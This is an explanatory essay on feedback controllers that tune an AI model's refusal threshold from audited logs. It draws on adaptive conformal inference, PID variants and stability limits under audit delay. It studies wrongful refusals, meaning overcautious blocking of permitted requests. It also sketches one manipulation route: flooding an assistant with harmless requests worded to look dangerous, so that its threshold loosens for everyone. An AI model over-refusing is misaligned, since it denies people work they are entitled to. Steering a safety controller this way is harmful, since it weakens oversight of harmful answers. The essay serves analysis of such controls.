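# Feedback control of AI model behaviour from logged past outputs

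## What counts as a feedback controller of model behaviour

Feedback control means measuring what a system does, comparing the measurement with a desired value, and using the difference to adjust the system. Engineers use it in cars, aircraft and chemical plants, and companies that run AI systems now apply versions of it to their models. A deployed assistant's log shows which requests it refused, which refusals users complained about, and which of its suggested edits they accepted. Some operators reduce that log to a count, a rate, a score or a set of rules, and use the result to make the model more cautious or more assertive. The reduced log is the record, and the rule that uses it to change the model's later behaviour is the controller.

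The household thermostat is the usual introductory example of feedback control. It measures the room's temperature, compares it with the setting on the dial, and turns the furnace on when the room is too cold. The heat then changes the temperature that the thermostat measures next, which makes the system what engineers call a closed loop. A boiler on a timer, which heats for the same hours whatever the temperature, is an open loop. With a closed loop, the designer doesn't need to foresee why the room will get cold. A University of Illinois lecture on control gives doors opening, the weather and the number of people in the house as examples of disturbances, and the thermostat corrects for all of them using only its temperature measurement.

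### One assistant, one threshold

An assistant might give every request a risk score from 0 to 1 and refuse any request that scores at or above a refusal threshold, θ. Raising θ makes the assistant more permissive. Such scores are easy to get. For example, the model described in OpenAI's developer guide *Moderation* returns a number between 0 and 1 for each of thirteen categories of harm, and developers decide how to act on these numbers.

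Some refusals will be wrongful, meaning that the assistant should have answered. Suppose that every day auditors draw a random sample of requests, read the ones that the assistant refused, and count the wrongful refusals. Call their share of the whole sample w. The operator will tolerate 5%, and at the end of each day t a program applies this rule:

θ(t+1) = θ(t) + γ · (w(t) − 0.05)

Here w is the measured quantity, 5% is the target, and the error is w minus the target. Textbooks usually subtract the other way round, but with this sign a positive error means too many wrongful refusals. The controller can move the setting, θ. The gain, γ, determines how far θ moves for a given error. If γ is 0.5 and wrongful refusals are at 9%, θ goes from 0.70 to 0.72. The delay is the time between an output and the moment its measured result affects the controller. If the auditors need a week to finish,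 the adjustment on day 10 responds to refusals from day 3.

The denominator used to measure wrongful refusals matters. Given the same traffic, raising θ makes the assistant refuse fewer requests of every kind, so wrongful refusals can only fall or stay level as a share of all requests. But they might rise as a share of refusals. If the scores rank requests badly, a higher θ could remove correct refusals faster than wrongful ones, and the controller would adjust θ in the wrong direction.

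Each day's correction is added to all the earlier ones, so θ equals its starting value plus γ times the sum of every error so far. This is integral control. A proportional controller responds only to the present error, and a derivative term responds to how fast the error is changing; a PID controller combines all three. According to FBSwiki's *Introduction*, part of the companion site to a control textbook, proportional action alone does not force the error to zero, but integral action ensures that the error is zero once the system has settled. A proportional correction vanishes when the error does, so the setting moves back towards the value that caused the error, whereas an integral controller keeps its accumulated correction.

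If each rise of 0.01 in θ lowers the rate of wrongful refusals by half a percentage point, then with γ at 0.5 and no delay, the error shrinks by a quarter every day. After ten days, a rate that began at 9% falls to about 5.2%. Engineers call this negative feedback because the correction opposes the error. If the plus sign in the rule were a minus, the error would grow by a quarter every day, which is positive feedback. A Toronto Metropolitan University textbook gives the example of a live microphone in front of a speaker.

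A loop can get the wrong sign by accident when its operator misreads the evidence. For example, an operator who takes a high refusal count as proof that users have turned hostile, and lowers θ in response, gets more refusals, which seem to confirm the hostility. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) describes the same pattern in policing, where prediction software sends officers back to the same neighbourhoods regardless of the real crime rate, because it registers crime only where they patrol.

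Negative feedback also has drawbacks. According to FBSwiki, feedback can cause instability if engineers use it badly, and it carries sensor noise into the system. The assistant's sensor is an audit. With 200 requests in the daily sample and a true rate of exactly 5%, sampling error typically moves the measured rate by about 1.5 percentage points, which shifts θ by nearly 0.008 even though the true rate hasn't changed.

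### Three conditions for membership

An arrangement counts as a feedback controller of model behaviour if it meets three conditions:

1. The model's behaviour depends on an aggregated record of its past outputs and of reactions to them.
2. A rule or a routine process turns the record into a change.
3. The change affects what the record will contain next.

The word "aggregated" excludes ordinary chatbots, which reread the conversation so far before each reply. A chatbot's past outputs influence its next one, but nobody has evaluated them. A commenter on the forum post *Dangers of Closed-Loop AI* rightly argues that a model that takes in its own text is merely autoregressive, and that the loop closes only when some evaluation of the output comes back as input. Complaints, audits, appeals and accepted edits are all such evaluations, though their quality varies widely.

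The requirement that the change affect the next record is easier to overlook. An operator who retunes θ every month on a table of harmful requests published by an outside body does not meet it, because the assistant's refusals have no influence on next month's table. Pagan and colleagues draw a similar line for models that their operators retrain. A hiring algorithm is retrained only on data about the candidates the firm hired, so its decisions affect its future training data. If every case entered the data regardless of the decision, they would call the result an open-loop system with memory. In their scheme, decisions can still affect later data in other ways, for instance by discouraging some people from applying again. The assistant's refusals can affect its own logs in a similar way, because users who are refused too often leave and stop sending requests.

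### What the controller moves

The setting can be a number, as it is for the assistant. In *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026), it is a cut-off between answering and abstaining that moves according to observed errors. The setting can also be a set of rules. *LiSA* (Kim, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) uses a guardrail, a filter that allows or refuses what an AI agent is about to do, and updates a separate memory without changing the guardrail itself. Users report some of the guardrail's mistakes, and a language model periodically turns the new reports into short written policies, each with a verdict. One such policy allows people to share public information even if they work in a confidential role. When a later request resembles the old cases, the matching policies are added to the guardrail's prompt and may change the outcome.

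This design has no γ, but a threshold on estimated accuracy plays a comparable role. The system counts the cases that support and contradict each broad policy, and the policy takes effect only when a cautious estimate of its accuracy clears the threshold. The estimate is a low quantile of a Beta distribution with parameters 1 + supports and 1 + contradictions. At the 10% quantile, one supporting case with no contradictions gives 0.32, and twenty give 0.90. A policy with a perfect record over very few cases therefore does not take effect yet. The operator can set separate thresholds for policies that refuse and policies that allow, making the system quicker to tighten than to loosen, or the reverse.

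*VEPA* (Nguyen, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) uses executable rules instead of the sentences used in LiSA. One rule, for example, blocks confidential data from being sent to a recipient outside the organisation. After each batch of feedback, a language model proposes edits to the rule set, and a deterministic checker rejects any version in which two rules would give opposite verdicts on the same event. A new rule can decide events only after supporting evidence has accumulated, and it loses that authority if later feedback contradicts it. Neither LiSA nor VEPA sets a numerical target such as 5%. The implicit target is no mistakes in the feedback, which is weaker than no mistakes at all because feedback can miss some.

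The controller can also change the model's weights, as the coding company Cursor does when it retrains its Composer model on signals from live use. The definition treats all of these changes alike, though in practice changes to the weights are much harder to interpret. An engineer can read θ directly and restore last week's value, and can at least inspect a list of rules.

Records differ in whose history they hold. A shared record pools many users' history and changes behaviour for all of them. Everyone's refusals move the same θ, and one user's complaints can alter the answers another user gets. An account record covers one user or session and changes behaviour only there. For example, some filters tighten for a single account after repeated violations, and OpenAI suggests "intervening with accounts that submit flagged content" as one use of its moderation scores.

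### Near misses

Many people who work on language models now draw ideas from control theory. The survey *When control meets large language models* (2026) covers research that treats the model as a dynamical system and links it to outside controllers that monitor its outputs and send corrections. A fair amount of this work falls outside the definition, as do several products that adjust their strictness.

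A fixed filter is clearly not a feedback controller, because its past errors don't change its settings. Google's *Safety settings*, the documentation for developers who build on its Gemini models, describes adjustable filters for five categories such as hate speech or dangerous content. For each category, a developer can block material with a high probability of harm, medium and above, or low and above, or can switch the filter off, which is the default for recent models. Protections against a few core harms always stay on. The chosen level stays the same however many times the filter wrongly blocks something. The effect of a fixed filter can still drift. OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the model that produces its moderation scores, and warns that policies built on the scores may need recalibration. A threshold of 0.7 could become stricter or looser without anybody changing it, which is a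 decent reason for wanting feedback.

The word "adaptive" often means only that a threshold varies. *Improving LLM Reliability Through Hybrid Abstention and Adaptive Detection* (Sharma, Tapas and Patra, 2026) describes a system with a base safety threshold of 0.8, plus 0.15 for medical questions and minus 0.10 for creative writing. (The scores run the opposite way from the assistant's. This system abstains when a score falls below the threshold, so a higher threshold is stricter.) The variation seems to help, since false positives on a test set labelled by subject fell from 15 to 3 compared with fixed thresholds. But the researchers chose the offsets before the evaluation, and nothing the system does changes them. The formula also includes a term for each user's trust level, but the tests only simulated it, and the paper gives no rule for how trust rises or falls. If a rule updated trust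 from each user's logged history, the design would become a controller with an account record.

Other systems use real feedback, but on the wrong timescale. Activation steering changes a language model's behaviour by altering its internal activations as it processes a prompt, often by adding a vector to them. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (Nguyen, Vu and colleagues, 2025) builds a PID controller for this purpose, with the model's layers taking the place of time. The error at each layer is the gap between the average activations for two contrasting sets of prompts. The steering vector combines the present gap (the proportional term), the sum of the gaps at earlier layers (the integral term), and the change since the previous layer (the derivative term). As in standard control theory, proportional steering alone leaves a residual error, the integral term removes it but causes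 overshoot, and the derivative term damps the overshoot. The method reduced the share of toxic outputs from one small model, Gemma2-2B, from 4.17% to 0.51%. However, the controller accumulates errors only across layers. The prompts it uses to measure them come from training data, and the resulting vectors are the same for every user.

Unlike the assistant's controller, which responds to past outputs, a predictive guardrail responds to a forecast of where an action will lead. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) train a guardrail in simulators to estimate whether an action will lead to failure some steps later, and to substitute a safer action if so. In a simulated driving task, their guardrail brought the car safely to its goal in 77.3% of runs, against 44.4% for a version trained on a language model's verdict about one action at a time. The guardrail does use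 feedback within a run, since the car's position after one action informs the next. But its definition of failure stays fixed, which Pandya and colleagues list as a limitation, and it is not retuned using pooled records from deployment.

Human staff who read a year of complaints and then revise the policy once do not count as a feedback controller, because they have not set up a process that will turn the next year's complaints into another revision. Meta's decision in January 2025 to require more confidence before its systems removed posts looks like a one-off revision of this kind.

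It is harder to say whether a team that repeatedly revises a model counts as a feedback controller. *Dangers of Closed-Loop AI* concedes, rightly it seems, that even an open-loop AI belongs to a larger closed loop once people keep improving it. The answer depends on how predictable the people are. If a committee meets every month, looks at the rate of wrongful refusals, and loosens the threshold whenever the rate is above 5%, it follows much the same rule as a program would, with a month's delay and a gain that depends on the members' habits. It can overshoot for the same reasons. If the committee also weighs the rate against a new law, a lawsuit and a story in the press, an outsider could not predict its decision from the logged outputs alone. Most real teams probably fall somewhere between these two cases.

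### The argument that self-correction is enough

The case for trusting such systems has solid engineering behind it. Feedback can keep a system working as intended when conditions change, and it does so without a diagnosis. The assistant's controller needs no theory of why wrongful refusals went up last week. To get from there to the claim that a system correcting itself from its record will stay well behaved, one needs four premises:

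1. The record measures what matters.
2. The loop settles.
3. A correct average is good enough.
4. Nobody is steering the record.

Each of these conditions can fail while the others hold. The auditors read only refusals, so w leaves out dangerous requests that the assistant answered, and θ can rise even as those answers cause harm. If the audits arrive a week late, the controller keeps loosening for days after the problem has gone. An overall rate of 5% can mean 1% for 90% of users and 41% for the other 10%. A group that floods the assistant with harmless requests worded to look dangerous will increase wrongful refusals, and the controller will respond by raising θ for everybody.

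Of these failures, only the late audits necessarily have a lasting effect on w. With the others, the operator's chart can show a steady 5% throughout.

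## Holding an average on target

Keeping the operator's chart at 5% is the easy part. Statisticians have proved in a few lines that a very simple controller will hold its long-run average error at or below a target, whatever requests it receives. But the proof covers only the average, which an assistant can meet in ways no operator would want.

### Adaptive conformal inference

The rule comes from forecasting. A forecaster may want a range for tomorrow's electricity demand that contains the true figure 90% of the time. Conformal prediction, a family of statistical methods, sets the width of the range from past errors. If 90% of earlier forecasts fell within 300 megawatts of the truth, the next range extends 300 megawatts either way. This works when the past cases and the next one are exchangeable, which roughly means their order carries no information. Demand, prices and epidemics change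 over time, so the condition often fails.

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, replaced the condition with feedback. After every outcome, their method widens the next range slightly if the last one missed and narrows it slightly if it didn't. They tried it on vote totals from the 2020 US presidential election in about 3,000 counties, ordered by time zone from east to west. Coverage fell where the time zone changed when the ranges used a fixed setting, but stayed near 90% with the adaptive method. They also tried it on the volatility of twelve stocks. Their main figure shows four stocks on which the fixed method clearly failed, so it probably overstates the usual benefit, but the adaptive method did well on all twelve.

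For the assistant, the rule becomes:

θ(t+1) = θ(t) + γ · (err(t) − α)

Here err(t) is 1 if decision t was a wrongful refusal and 0 otherwise, and α is the target, 0.05. The update is the daily rule from the previous section, applied after every decision. With γ at 0.005, the value Gibbs and Candès used, a wrongful refusal raises θ by 0.00475 and any other decision lowers it by 0.00025. Nineteen other decisions therefore undo one wrongful refusal, so θ can stay near a fixed level only if about one decision in 20 is a wrongful refusal.

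Only refusals need checking, since an answered request can't be a wrongful refusal. We assume for now that someone judges every refusal immediately and honestly. We drop each part of that assumption in later sections.

### The proof

Each update adds γ · (err(t) − α) to θ. After T decisions, the updates add up to:

θ(T+1) = θ(1) + γ · (number of errors − αT)

Dividing by γT and rearranging gives:

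average error − α = (θ(T+1) − θ(1)) / (γT)

The average can therefore stay well above the target only if θ keeps climbing, and θ can't climb far. Risk scores never exceed 1. Once θ is above 1, the assistant refuses nothing, so it makes no wrongful refusals and θ falls. Any upward step must start at 1 or below, and so it ends no higher than 1 + γ(1 − α). Putting that ceiling in place of θ(T+1) gives the guarantee:

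average error ≤ α + (1 − θ(1) + γ(1 − α)) / (γT)

If θ starts at 0.5, the numerator is 0.50475, and dividing it by γ gives about 101. However long the assistant runs, it can make at most 101 wrongful refusals beyond its 5% allowance. The worst-case rate of wrongful refusals is therefore about 15.1% over 1,000 decisions, 6.0% over 10,000 and 5.1% over 100,000. Gibbs and Candès argue that a bound of this kind is close to the best possible just after the start, when nobody knows how far the first setting is from the right one.

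The proof makes no assumptions about the users or the model, so the bound would hold even if the assistant assigned risk scores to requests at random.

The guarantee depends on the controller being free to stop refusing requests entirely when θ reaches its limit. Suppose the operator caps θ at 0.9 so that the assistant always refuses the most dangerous-looking requests. If harmless requests with scores above 0.9 make up 8% of traffic, wrongful refusals will never fall below 8%. Protections that always stay on, like those Google keeps for a few core harms, limit any guarantee about wrongful refusals in the same way.

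The forecasting version also keeps the average from settling below the target, a guarantee the assistant lacks. A forecaster's range never misses at one limit, where it includes every value, and always misses at the other, where it is empty. But an assistant that refuses everything makes no error when it refuses a harmful request. If nearly all the traffic is malicious, wrongful refusals will stay below 5% and θ will keep sinking, even past zero (a case of windup).

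### Why one threshold can't guarantee both errors

An operator who worries more about harmful answers can run the mirror image of this controller. Let harm(t) be 1 when the assistant answers a harmful request, and let β be the tolerated rate:

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − γ · (harm(t) − β)

A harmful answer now lowers θ. By the same sum, the average rate of harmful answers is at most β + (θ(1) + γ(1 − β)) / (γT). This proof relies on the controller being able to make the assistant refuse everything, so that it gives no harmful answers when θ is 0 or below.

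The two guarantees can conflict, because reducing wrongful refusals means raising θ and reducing harmful answers means lowering it. Suppose that for a month every request gets a score of 0.6, and half the requests are harmful. If θ is 0.6 or lower, the assistant refuses every request, and half its decisions are wrongful refusals. If θ is higher, it answers every request, and half its decisions are harmful answers. Moving θ back and forth only divides the 50% between the two kinds of error. No update rule can fix this, because the scores don't distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. Even with more informative scores, the best threshold might misjudge 12% of requests, and targets of 5% and 1% couldn't both be met because they allow only 6% in total.

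A third option would restore both guarantees. The operator could run both controllers, each with its own threshold. The assistant would refuse requests that score at or above both thresholds and answer those that score below both, and human reviewers would decide the rest. Each controller could then reach its safe limit without forcing the other kind of error. However, nothing limits the reviewers' workload, and if the scores were useless, reviewers might have to read almost everything.

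### Conformal PID control

In *Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction*, Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani (2023) rebuilt the method, modelling it on the PID controller used in engineering. Their threshold is the sum of three terms, only one of which closely resembles the textbook term of the same name.

Angelopoulos and colleagues call the proportional term quantile tracking. It raises the threshold a step after a miss and lowers it after a hit, just as the assistant's rule does. The original method of Gibbs and Candès adjusts a percentile of past errors instead, and when that percentile rises above 100, the range becomes infinitely wide. Quantile tracking avoids this by moving the threshold directly. The label "proportional" is a little misleading, as Angelopoulos and colleagues point out. The steps accumulate, so this is integral control unless the controlled quantity is taken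 to be the change in the threshold.

The integral term adds a further correction based on the running excess E, the number of errors so far minus the number allowed:

correction = K · tan(E · log t / (C · t))

The operator picks the constants K and C. The tangent is nearly a straight line for small values and goes to infinity at π/2, so the correction is mild while E is small and very large when E gets too large. With C at 0.1, the correction becomes infinite when the excess reaches about 23 errors by decision 1,000 (2.3 percentage points above the target), or about 171 by decision 10,000 (1.7 points above). The integrator is "saturating" in that it drives the setting to its limit.

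The proof for this term has two cases. If E is above the permitted level, the correction pushes the threshold so high that the next decision can't be an error, and E falls. If E is below that level, one more error adds less than 1 to it. So E never exceeds the permitted level by more than 1. Because that level grows more slowly than the number of decisions, the average converges on the target. The argument also covers graded losses between 0 and 1, such as a severity rating, provided that one extreme setting always gives a loss of 0 and the other always gives 1.

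In place of the derivative term, Angelopoulos and colleagues use a "scorecaster", a second model that predicts where the threshold will need to be next. If chemistry students send the assistant harmless but alarming questions every weekday evening, a scorecaster could raise θ at five o'clock, before the wrongful refusals begin. A bad scorecaster can make the threshold jumpy, but it can't push the long-run average off target as long as the integrator is strong enough to outweigh it.

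The researchers tested the full controller on forecasts of COVID-19 deaths in California, made four weeks ahead with a target of 80% coverage. During ten weeks of the winter wave of 2020–21, the ranges used in official US forecasts missed eight times. With the controller, they missed three times, largely because the scorecaster had learned from errors in other states. On data without predictable trends, a scorecaster may only add noise, as happened in some of the stock-price tests.

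### Choosing the step size

The guarantee improves as γ grows, which makes a large γ look attractive. For the assistant, starting at θ = 0.5 with a target of 5%, the figures are:

| γ | Rise in θ after one wrongful refusal | Worst average after 1,000 decisions | Worst average after 10,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.00475 | 15.1% | 6.0% |
| 0.05 | 0.0475 | 6.1% | 5.1% |
| 2 | 1.9 | 5.1% | 5.0% |

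The controller in the last row is terrible, since a single error moves θ by almost twice the range of scores. A milder version of this problem occurs with real data. When Angelopoulos and colleagues ran the original adaptive method on Amazon's share price with a step of 0.005, coverage wandered noticeably around its 90% target. With a step of 0.1, coverage stayed very close to the target, but the method achieved this by frequently giving infinitely wide ranges.

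Gibbs and Candès derived a formula for the compromise, under simplifying assumptions about how the data change. The best γ is roughly the square root of twice the average distance that the ideal setting moves from one decision to the next. For example, if the ideal setting moves by an average of 0.0000125 per decision, the best γ is about 0.005. Operators rarely know this average distance in advance, and much of the later research is on methods that don't need it.

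Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, worked out the downside of a tight average when nothing is drifting. Suppose an ideal assistant has exactly a 5% chance of a wrongful refusal at each decision. Over 10,000 decisions, luck alone will typically move its total about 22 away from the expected 500. This deviation grows with the square root of the number of decisions, whereas the rule with γ at 0.005 always keeps excess errors to at most 101. Beyond roughly 215,000 decisions, the typical deviation would exceed that limit, so the controller has to keep moving θ away from its best value just to cancel out random runs.

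Suppose the average over T decisions must stay within a constant times T^(−β) of its target. A fixed step achieves β = 1, the strictest case. Gui and colleagues prove that for any β up to ½, some method can meet this limit on all data and still, on stable data, follow the right threshold about as closely as a method with no such limit. Above ½, the total deviation from correct behaviour must grow at least as fast as T^β. Shrinking the step over time is a popular remedy, but at β = ½ its total deviation grows as T^(3/4), compared with T^(1/2) for the best method. Over 10,000 decisions, ignoring constants, that is 1,000 compared with 100.

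Their best method estimates the threshold from past data as usual and overrides that estimate only when one more error would break the bound. An assistant built like this would barely change θ most of the time. Occasionally it would use up its allowance of wrongful refusals and have to answer the next request, however dangerous it looked. This behaviour is harmless in a weather forecast but seems odd in a safety filter.

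*Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (Liu, Dobriban and Orabona, 2026) describes a method that needs no step size. It makes imaginary bets on whether the next range will miss, and the size of the bet sets the width of the range. On American Express share prices, with a target of 95%, the method reached 93.2% and never missed more than four days in a row. An older betting method reached 92.0% and once missed 15 days in a row. A conventional method did slightly better than both, at 94.8% with no more than three misses in a row, but only after the researchers had tuned its step size on the same data.

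Another approach is to run many controllers at once. *Efficient conformal prediction intervals for time series* (Liu, Kang and colleagues, 2026) combines a library of PID controllers, giving more weight to those that have recently produced narrow ranges with few misses. In one simulation with a target of 90%, all 343 controllers had coverage between 90.1% and 90.9%, but their ranges differed in width. The combination's ranges were only about 2% narrower than those of a standard PID controller.

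Dupuy, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Relevance-Aware Thresholding in Online Conformal Prediction for Time Series*, keep the step but use a graded error signal. The threshold moves further after a wide miss than after a near one, which should prevent abrupt jumps. The long-run guarantee still holds if the integrator counts only hits and misses. If the integrator also uses the graded signal, the proof needs an extra condition, which they concede may be strong.

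### How a correct average can hide bad behaviour

With γ at 2, the assistant has the best guarantee in the table. Suppose θ is at 0.5 when the assistant wrongly refuses a request. θ jumps to 2.4, and the assistant answers the next 14 requests whatever they ask for. θ then falls until the assistant wrongly refuses another request, and the cycle repeats. Liu, Dobriban and Orabona describe the same cycle in forecasting, where a huge step makes the ranges alternate between enormous and useless, and they call coverage on its own "a meaningless metric".

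A system can even meet its target without using any feedback. *Practical Adversarial Multivalid Conformal Prediction* (2022), by Bastani, Gupta and colleagues, explains in a footnote that a system can do this by including every possible value in a fixed share of its ranges and no values in the rest. Suppose 80% of requests to the assistant are harmless. If it refuses every request on one day in 16 and answers every request, including the harmful ones, on the other 15, wrongful refusals average exactly 5% of all requests.

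Established methods can come close to this unintentionally. In the American Express test, an adaptive method called DtACI had 95.6% coverage, the closest to the target among the methods that exceeded it, but at least a tenth of its ranges were infinitely wide.

Errors can also cluster in time. An assistant that wrongly refuses 4% of its first 9,000 requests and 14% of the next 1,000 has an average of 5%. Angelopoulos and colleagues saw a similar pattern with Google's share price. Their integrator kept coverage steady for most of the series, but coverage swung more towards the end. They attributed this partly to the integrator summing errors over all time. By then, a long period of good coverage could offset a bad month in that sum.

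Nearly all the errors can fall on one group. Nurses who ask about overdoses and engineers who ask about malware send harmless requests with high risk scores. If all users share one record, these wrongful refusals are added to the same sum as everyone else's successes. Once the sum balances, θ stops rising, even if the assistant still refuses the nurses almost every time.

So a correct average is not good enough, even without delay, missing data or manipulation. It rules out a persistent excess of errors across all users, but an operator who wants more than that has to specify it separately.

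### Guarantees over windows

Without assumptions about the data, no useful method can guarantee the right error rate at every decision. According to the textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), a long-run average is generally the best one can hope for. A forecaster could guarantee coverage at each moment only with infinitely wide ranges, and an assistant could do so only by refusing nothing. Wang and Girolimetto (2026) note in *conformalForecast* that a correct long-run average doesn't imply correct coverage in every shorter window.

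The same sum still gives a weaker guarantee over windows. Over any stretch of decisions, the number of errors above target equals the change in θ divided by γ. If the operator also stops θ from falling below 0, this floor can only push θ up, so the excess is at most the change in θ divided by γ. θ can rise by at most 1 + γ(1 − α) over the stretch, so with γ at 0.005, any window has at most 201 excess errors. The error rate is then at most 7.0% in any 10,000 consecutive decisions and 25.1% in any 1,000. For a window of 200, the bound exceeds 100% and is useless.

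Raising γ to 0.05 lowers the worst rate in any 1,000 decisions to 7.1%, and in any 100 decisions to 26%. But θ then jumps by nearly 0.05 after each wrongful refusal, which could let through a batch of harmful requests that the assistant would have refused a moment earlier. Shrinking the step over time makes θ steadier, but a bad stretch can then last longer before θ changes enough to end it. Angelopoulos and colleagues suggest, but do not develop, an integrator that sums only recent errors, which should help over long series.

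Some methods guarantee low regret over every window, meaning that their total loss is close to that of the best fixed threshold for that window. This does not ensure that the average error rate stays on target. *The Relationship between No-Regret Learning and Online Conformal Prediction* (Ramalingam, Kiyani and Roth, 2025) gives a counterexample. Suppose the threshold needed to avoid an error alternates between 0.5 and 1, while the method chooses 0.4 and 0.9. The method makes an error every time, even though its choice is always only 0.1 below the required value, much closer on average than any fixed threshold could be.

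### Guarantees by group

If the groups don't overlap, the simplest remedy is to give each one its own controller and its own θ. Each group then has its own guarantee, but also its own allowance of 101 excess errors. Ten groups with 1,000 decisions each could have 1,010 excess errors in total, while a single controller over the same 10,000 decisions could have only 101. The worst-case error rate for each of the ten groups is 15.1%. A group with only 100 decisions gets no useful guarantee, although small groups are often the ones that most need protection.

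Real groups overlap, since a nurse may also write in Spanish. One early solution ran a controller for each group and, for people in several groups, used the threshold that allowed the fewest errors. For the assistant, that would be the highest θ, so it would answer more harmful requests than necessary. Ramalingam and colleagues study a less wasteful method, which gives each group a number and sets the threshold for a request to the sum of the numbers for all the groups it belongs to. After each outcome, the method adjusts those numbers together.

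They prove that the error rate in every group converges on the target, but the bound gets looser as groups become smaller or more numerous. With ten groups, a 5% target, a step of 0.005 and 10,000 decisions, the bound on the deviation for a group with 1,000 of those decisions is about 197 percentage points, which guarantees nothing. The deviations in their experiments were far smaller, and they conjecture that a much tighter bound holds for ordinary yes-or-no groups, but they couldn't prove it.

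Bastani, Gupta and colleagues also require the right error rate among decisions made at the same threshold. The assistant that refuses everything one day in 16 would fail this requirement, because its rate of wrongful refusals is 80% on that day and zero on the others. Again, this requires more data. With ten groups and 20 threshold levels, the controller has to keep 200 separate rates on target. After 10,000 decisions, each rate would be based on an average of 50 decisions, with two or three expected errors. Liu, Dobriban and Orabona say the method also adapts slowly to abrupt changes.

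All these group methods require the operator to know which groups a request belongs to before the assistant decides. An operator may not know that a user is a nurse, and may have good reasons not to ask. Somebody also has to list the groups, and only the overall average protects users in a group that nobody listed.

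## Gain, delay and stability

The guarantees in the previous section assumed that someone judges every refusal immediately. When audits arrive late, the controller overcorrects, then has to undo the correction using equally old measurements. With enough gain or delay, wrongful refusals can rise and fall indefinitely even though nothing outside the loop is changing, which is called loop oscillation.

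A loop is stable if the error dies away after a disturbance. Overshoot is how far the measured rate passes the target on its way back, and damping is whatever makes each swing smaller than the last. Shock absorbers damp a car's bouncing after a bump, so the car bounces for longer when they are worn. A stable loop may still overshoot many times before it settles, so stability alone is a weak requirement.

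### The limit on gain and delay

Suppose the wrongful refusal rate, w, falls by k for each unit rise in θ, and the controller uses a measurement that is d updates old. With e(t) for the error, w(t) − 0.05, the rule becomes:

θ(t+1) = θ(t) + γ · e(t−d)

This changes w by −k times the change in θ, so if nothing else affects w:

e(t+1) = e(t) − γk · e(t−d)

The product γk is the share of the measured error that one update removes. Without delay, each update multiplies the error by 1 − γk. The error shrinks smoothly if γk is below 1, alternates in sign while shrinking if γk is between 1 and 2, and grows if γk is above 2.

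With delay, the limit of stability is the case where a swing neither grows nor shrinks. Let e(t) = cos(φt), where φ is the angle that the swing covers in one update. By a standard trigonometric identity:

e(t+1) − e(t) = −2 sin(φ/2) · sin(φ(t + ½))

The loop's equation requires this to equal −γk · cos(φ(t−d)). The two waves have the same height if γk = 2 sin(φ/2). A sine is a cosine delayed by a quarter of a cycle, so the waves coincide in time if φ(d + ½) = π/2, which gives φ = π/(2d+1). The loop is therefore stable only if:

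0 < γk < 2 sin(π/(4d+2))

At the limit, a full oscillation takes 2π/φ = 4d+2 updates. The waves also coincide at other values of φ, but only with a larger γk. Itkin (2026) proves in *Delayed Verification in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* that every disturbance dies away below the limit and that stability never returns at higher gains.

Delay can make an integral controller unstable because the controller's setting already lags a quarter of a cycle behind the error, as it keeps rising until the error changes sign. At the stability limit, the delay adds another quarter of a cycle, so the correction arrives half a cycle late and reinforces the swing.

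| Delay d, in updates | Stable if γk is below | Updates per swing at the limit | Largest γk without overshoot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.618 | 10 | 0.148 |
| 5 | 0.285 | 22 | 0.067 |
| 7 | 0.209 | 30 | 0.049 |

The last column is d^d / (d+1)^(d+1), the largest γk for which an error can shrink without changing sign. For delays of a few updates or more, γk(d + ½) must stay below about 1.57 for stability and below about 0.37 to avoid overshoot.

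In the opening example, γ and k are both 0.5, so γk is 0.25. With daily updates, the loop is stable if audits take five days. It is unstable if they take six days, because the limit on γk is then 0.241, or if they take seven. Suppose a change in traffic pushes wrongful refusals from 5% to 6%. With a five-day delay, the rate falls to 4.1% on day 14, rises to 5.7% on day 26 and falls to 4.4% on day 37. The swings keep shrinking, but after four months they are still about 0.15 percentage points either way. With a seven-day delay, the rate falls to 3.6% on day 18, rises to 6.8% on day 33 and falls to 2.7% on day 47. By about day 100 the equation gives a negative rate, so it no longer applies. The real rate can't fall below zero or exceed the share of requests that are harmless, which limits the size of the swings.

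An operator who reads only monthly reports could easily miss these swings. With the seven-day delay, each swing lasts about 29 days, so the averages for the first two months are both within about 0.1 percentage points of 5%. The guarantee on the long-run average also still holds with a fixed delay, though with a larger allowance for excess errors.

Stability depends on how many updates the controller makes before feedback arrives, so frequent updates can make the loop unstable even when the delay is short. The previous section's controller updated θ after every decision with γ at 0.005. If k is 0.5, γk is 0.0025 and the loop becomes unstable once the delay exceeds 627 decisions. An assistant that handles a million requests a day makes that many decisions in under a minute. If its audits take a day, γ has to be about 1,600 times smaller to keep the loop stable.

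### Smoothing as delay

The audit's sampling error, typically about 1.5 points with 200 requests a day, makes the problem worse. With γk at 0.25 and no delay, the controller's responses to this error typically move the true rate by about 0.6 points. A five-day delay roughly triples that movement, because the error keeps restarting swings that take months to fade.

Averaging several days of audits reduces sampling error but adds delay, because an average over the last m days describes the situation roughly (m−1)/2 days ago. A seven-day average cuts the sampling error from 1.5 points to about 0.6 and adds three days of delay. If the audits already take five days, the total delay is eight, and the limit on γk falls from 0.285 to about 0.185. The exact limit is 0.198, since averaging also slightly reduces the size of the swing. Averaging therefore destabilises the loop with γk at 0.25, which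 was stable before.

Lowering the gain γ is usually a better way to deal with noise. An integral controller already sums its measurements, so with a small γ it responds mainly to errors that persist, and the measurements are not delayed any further. A larger audit sample would also help, unless the same auditors then need twice as long to finish, which would add delay.

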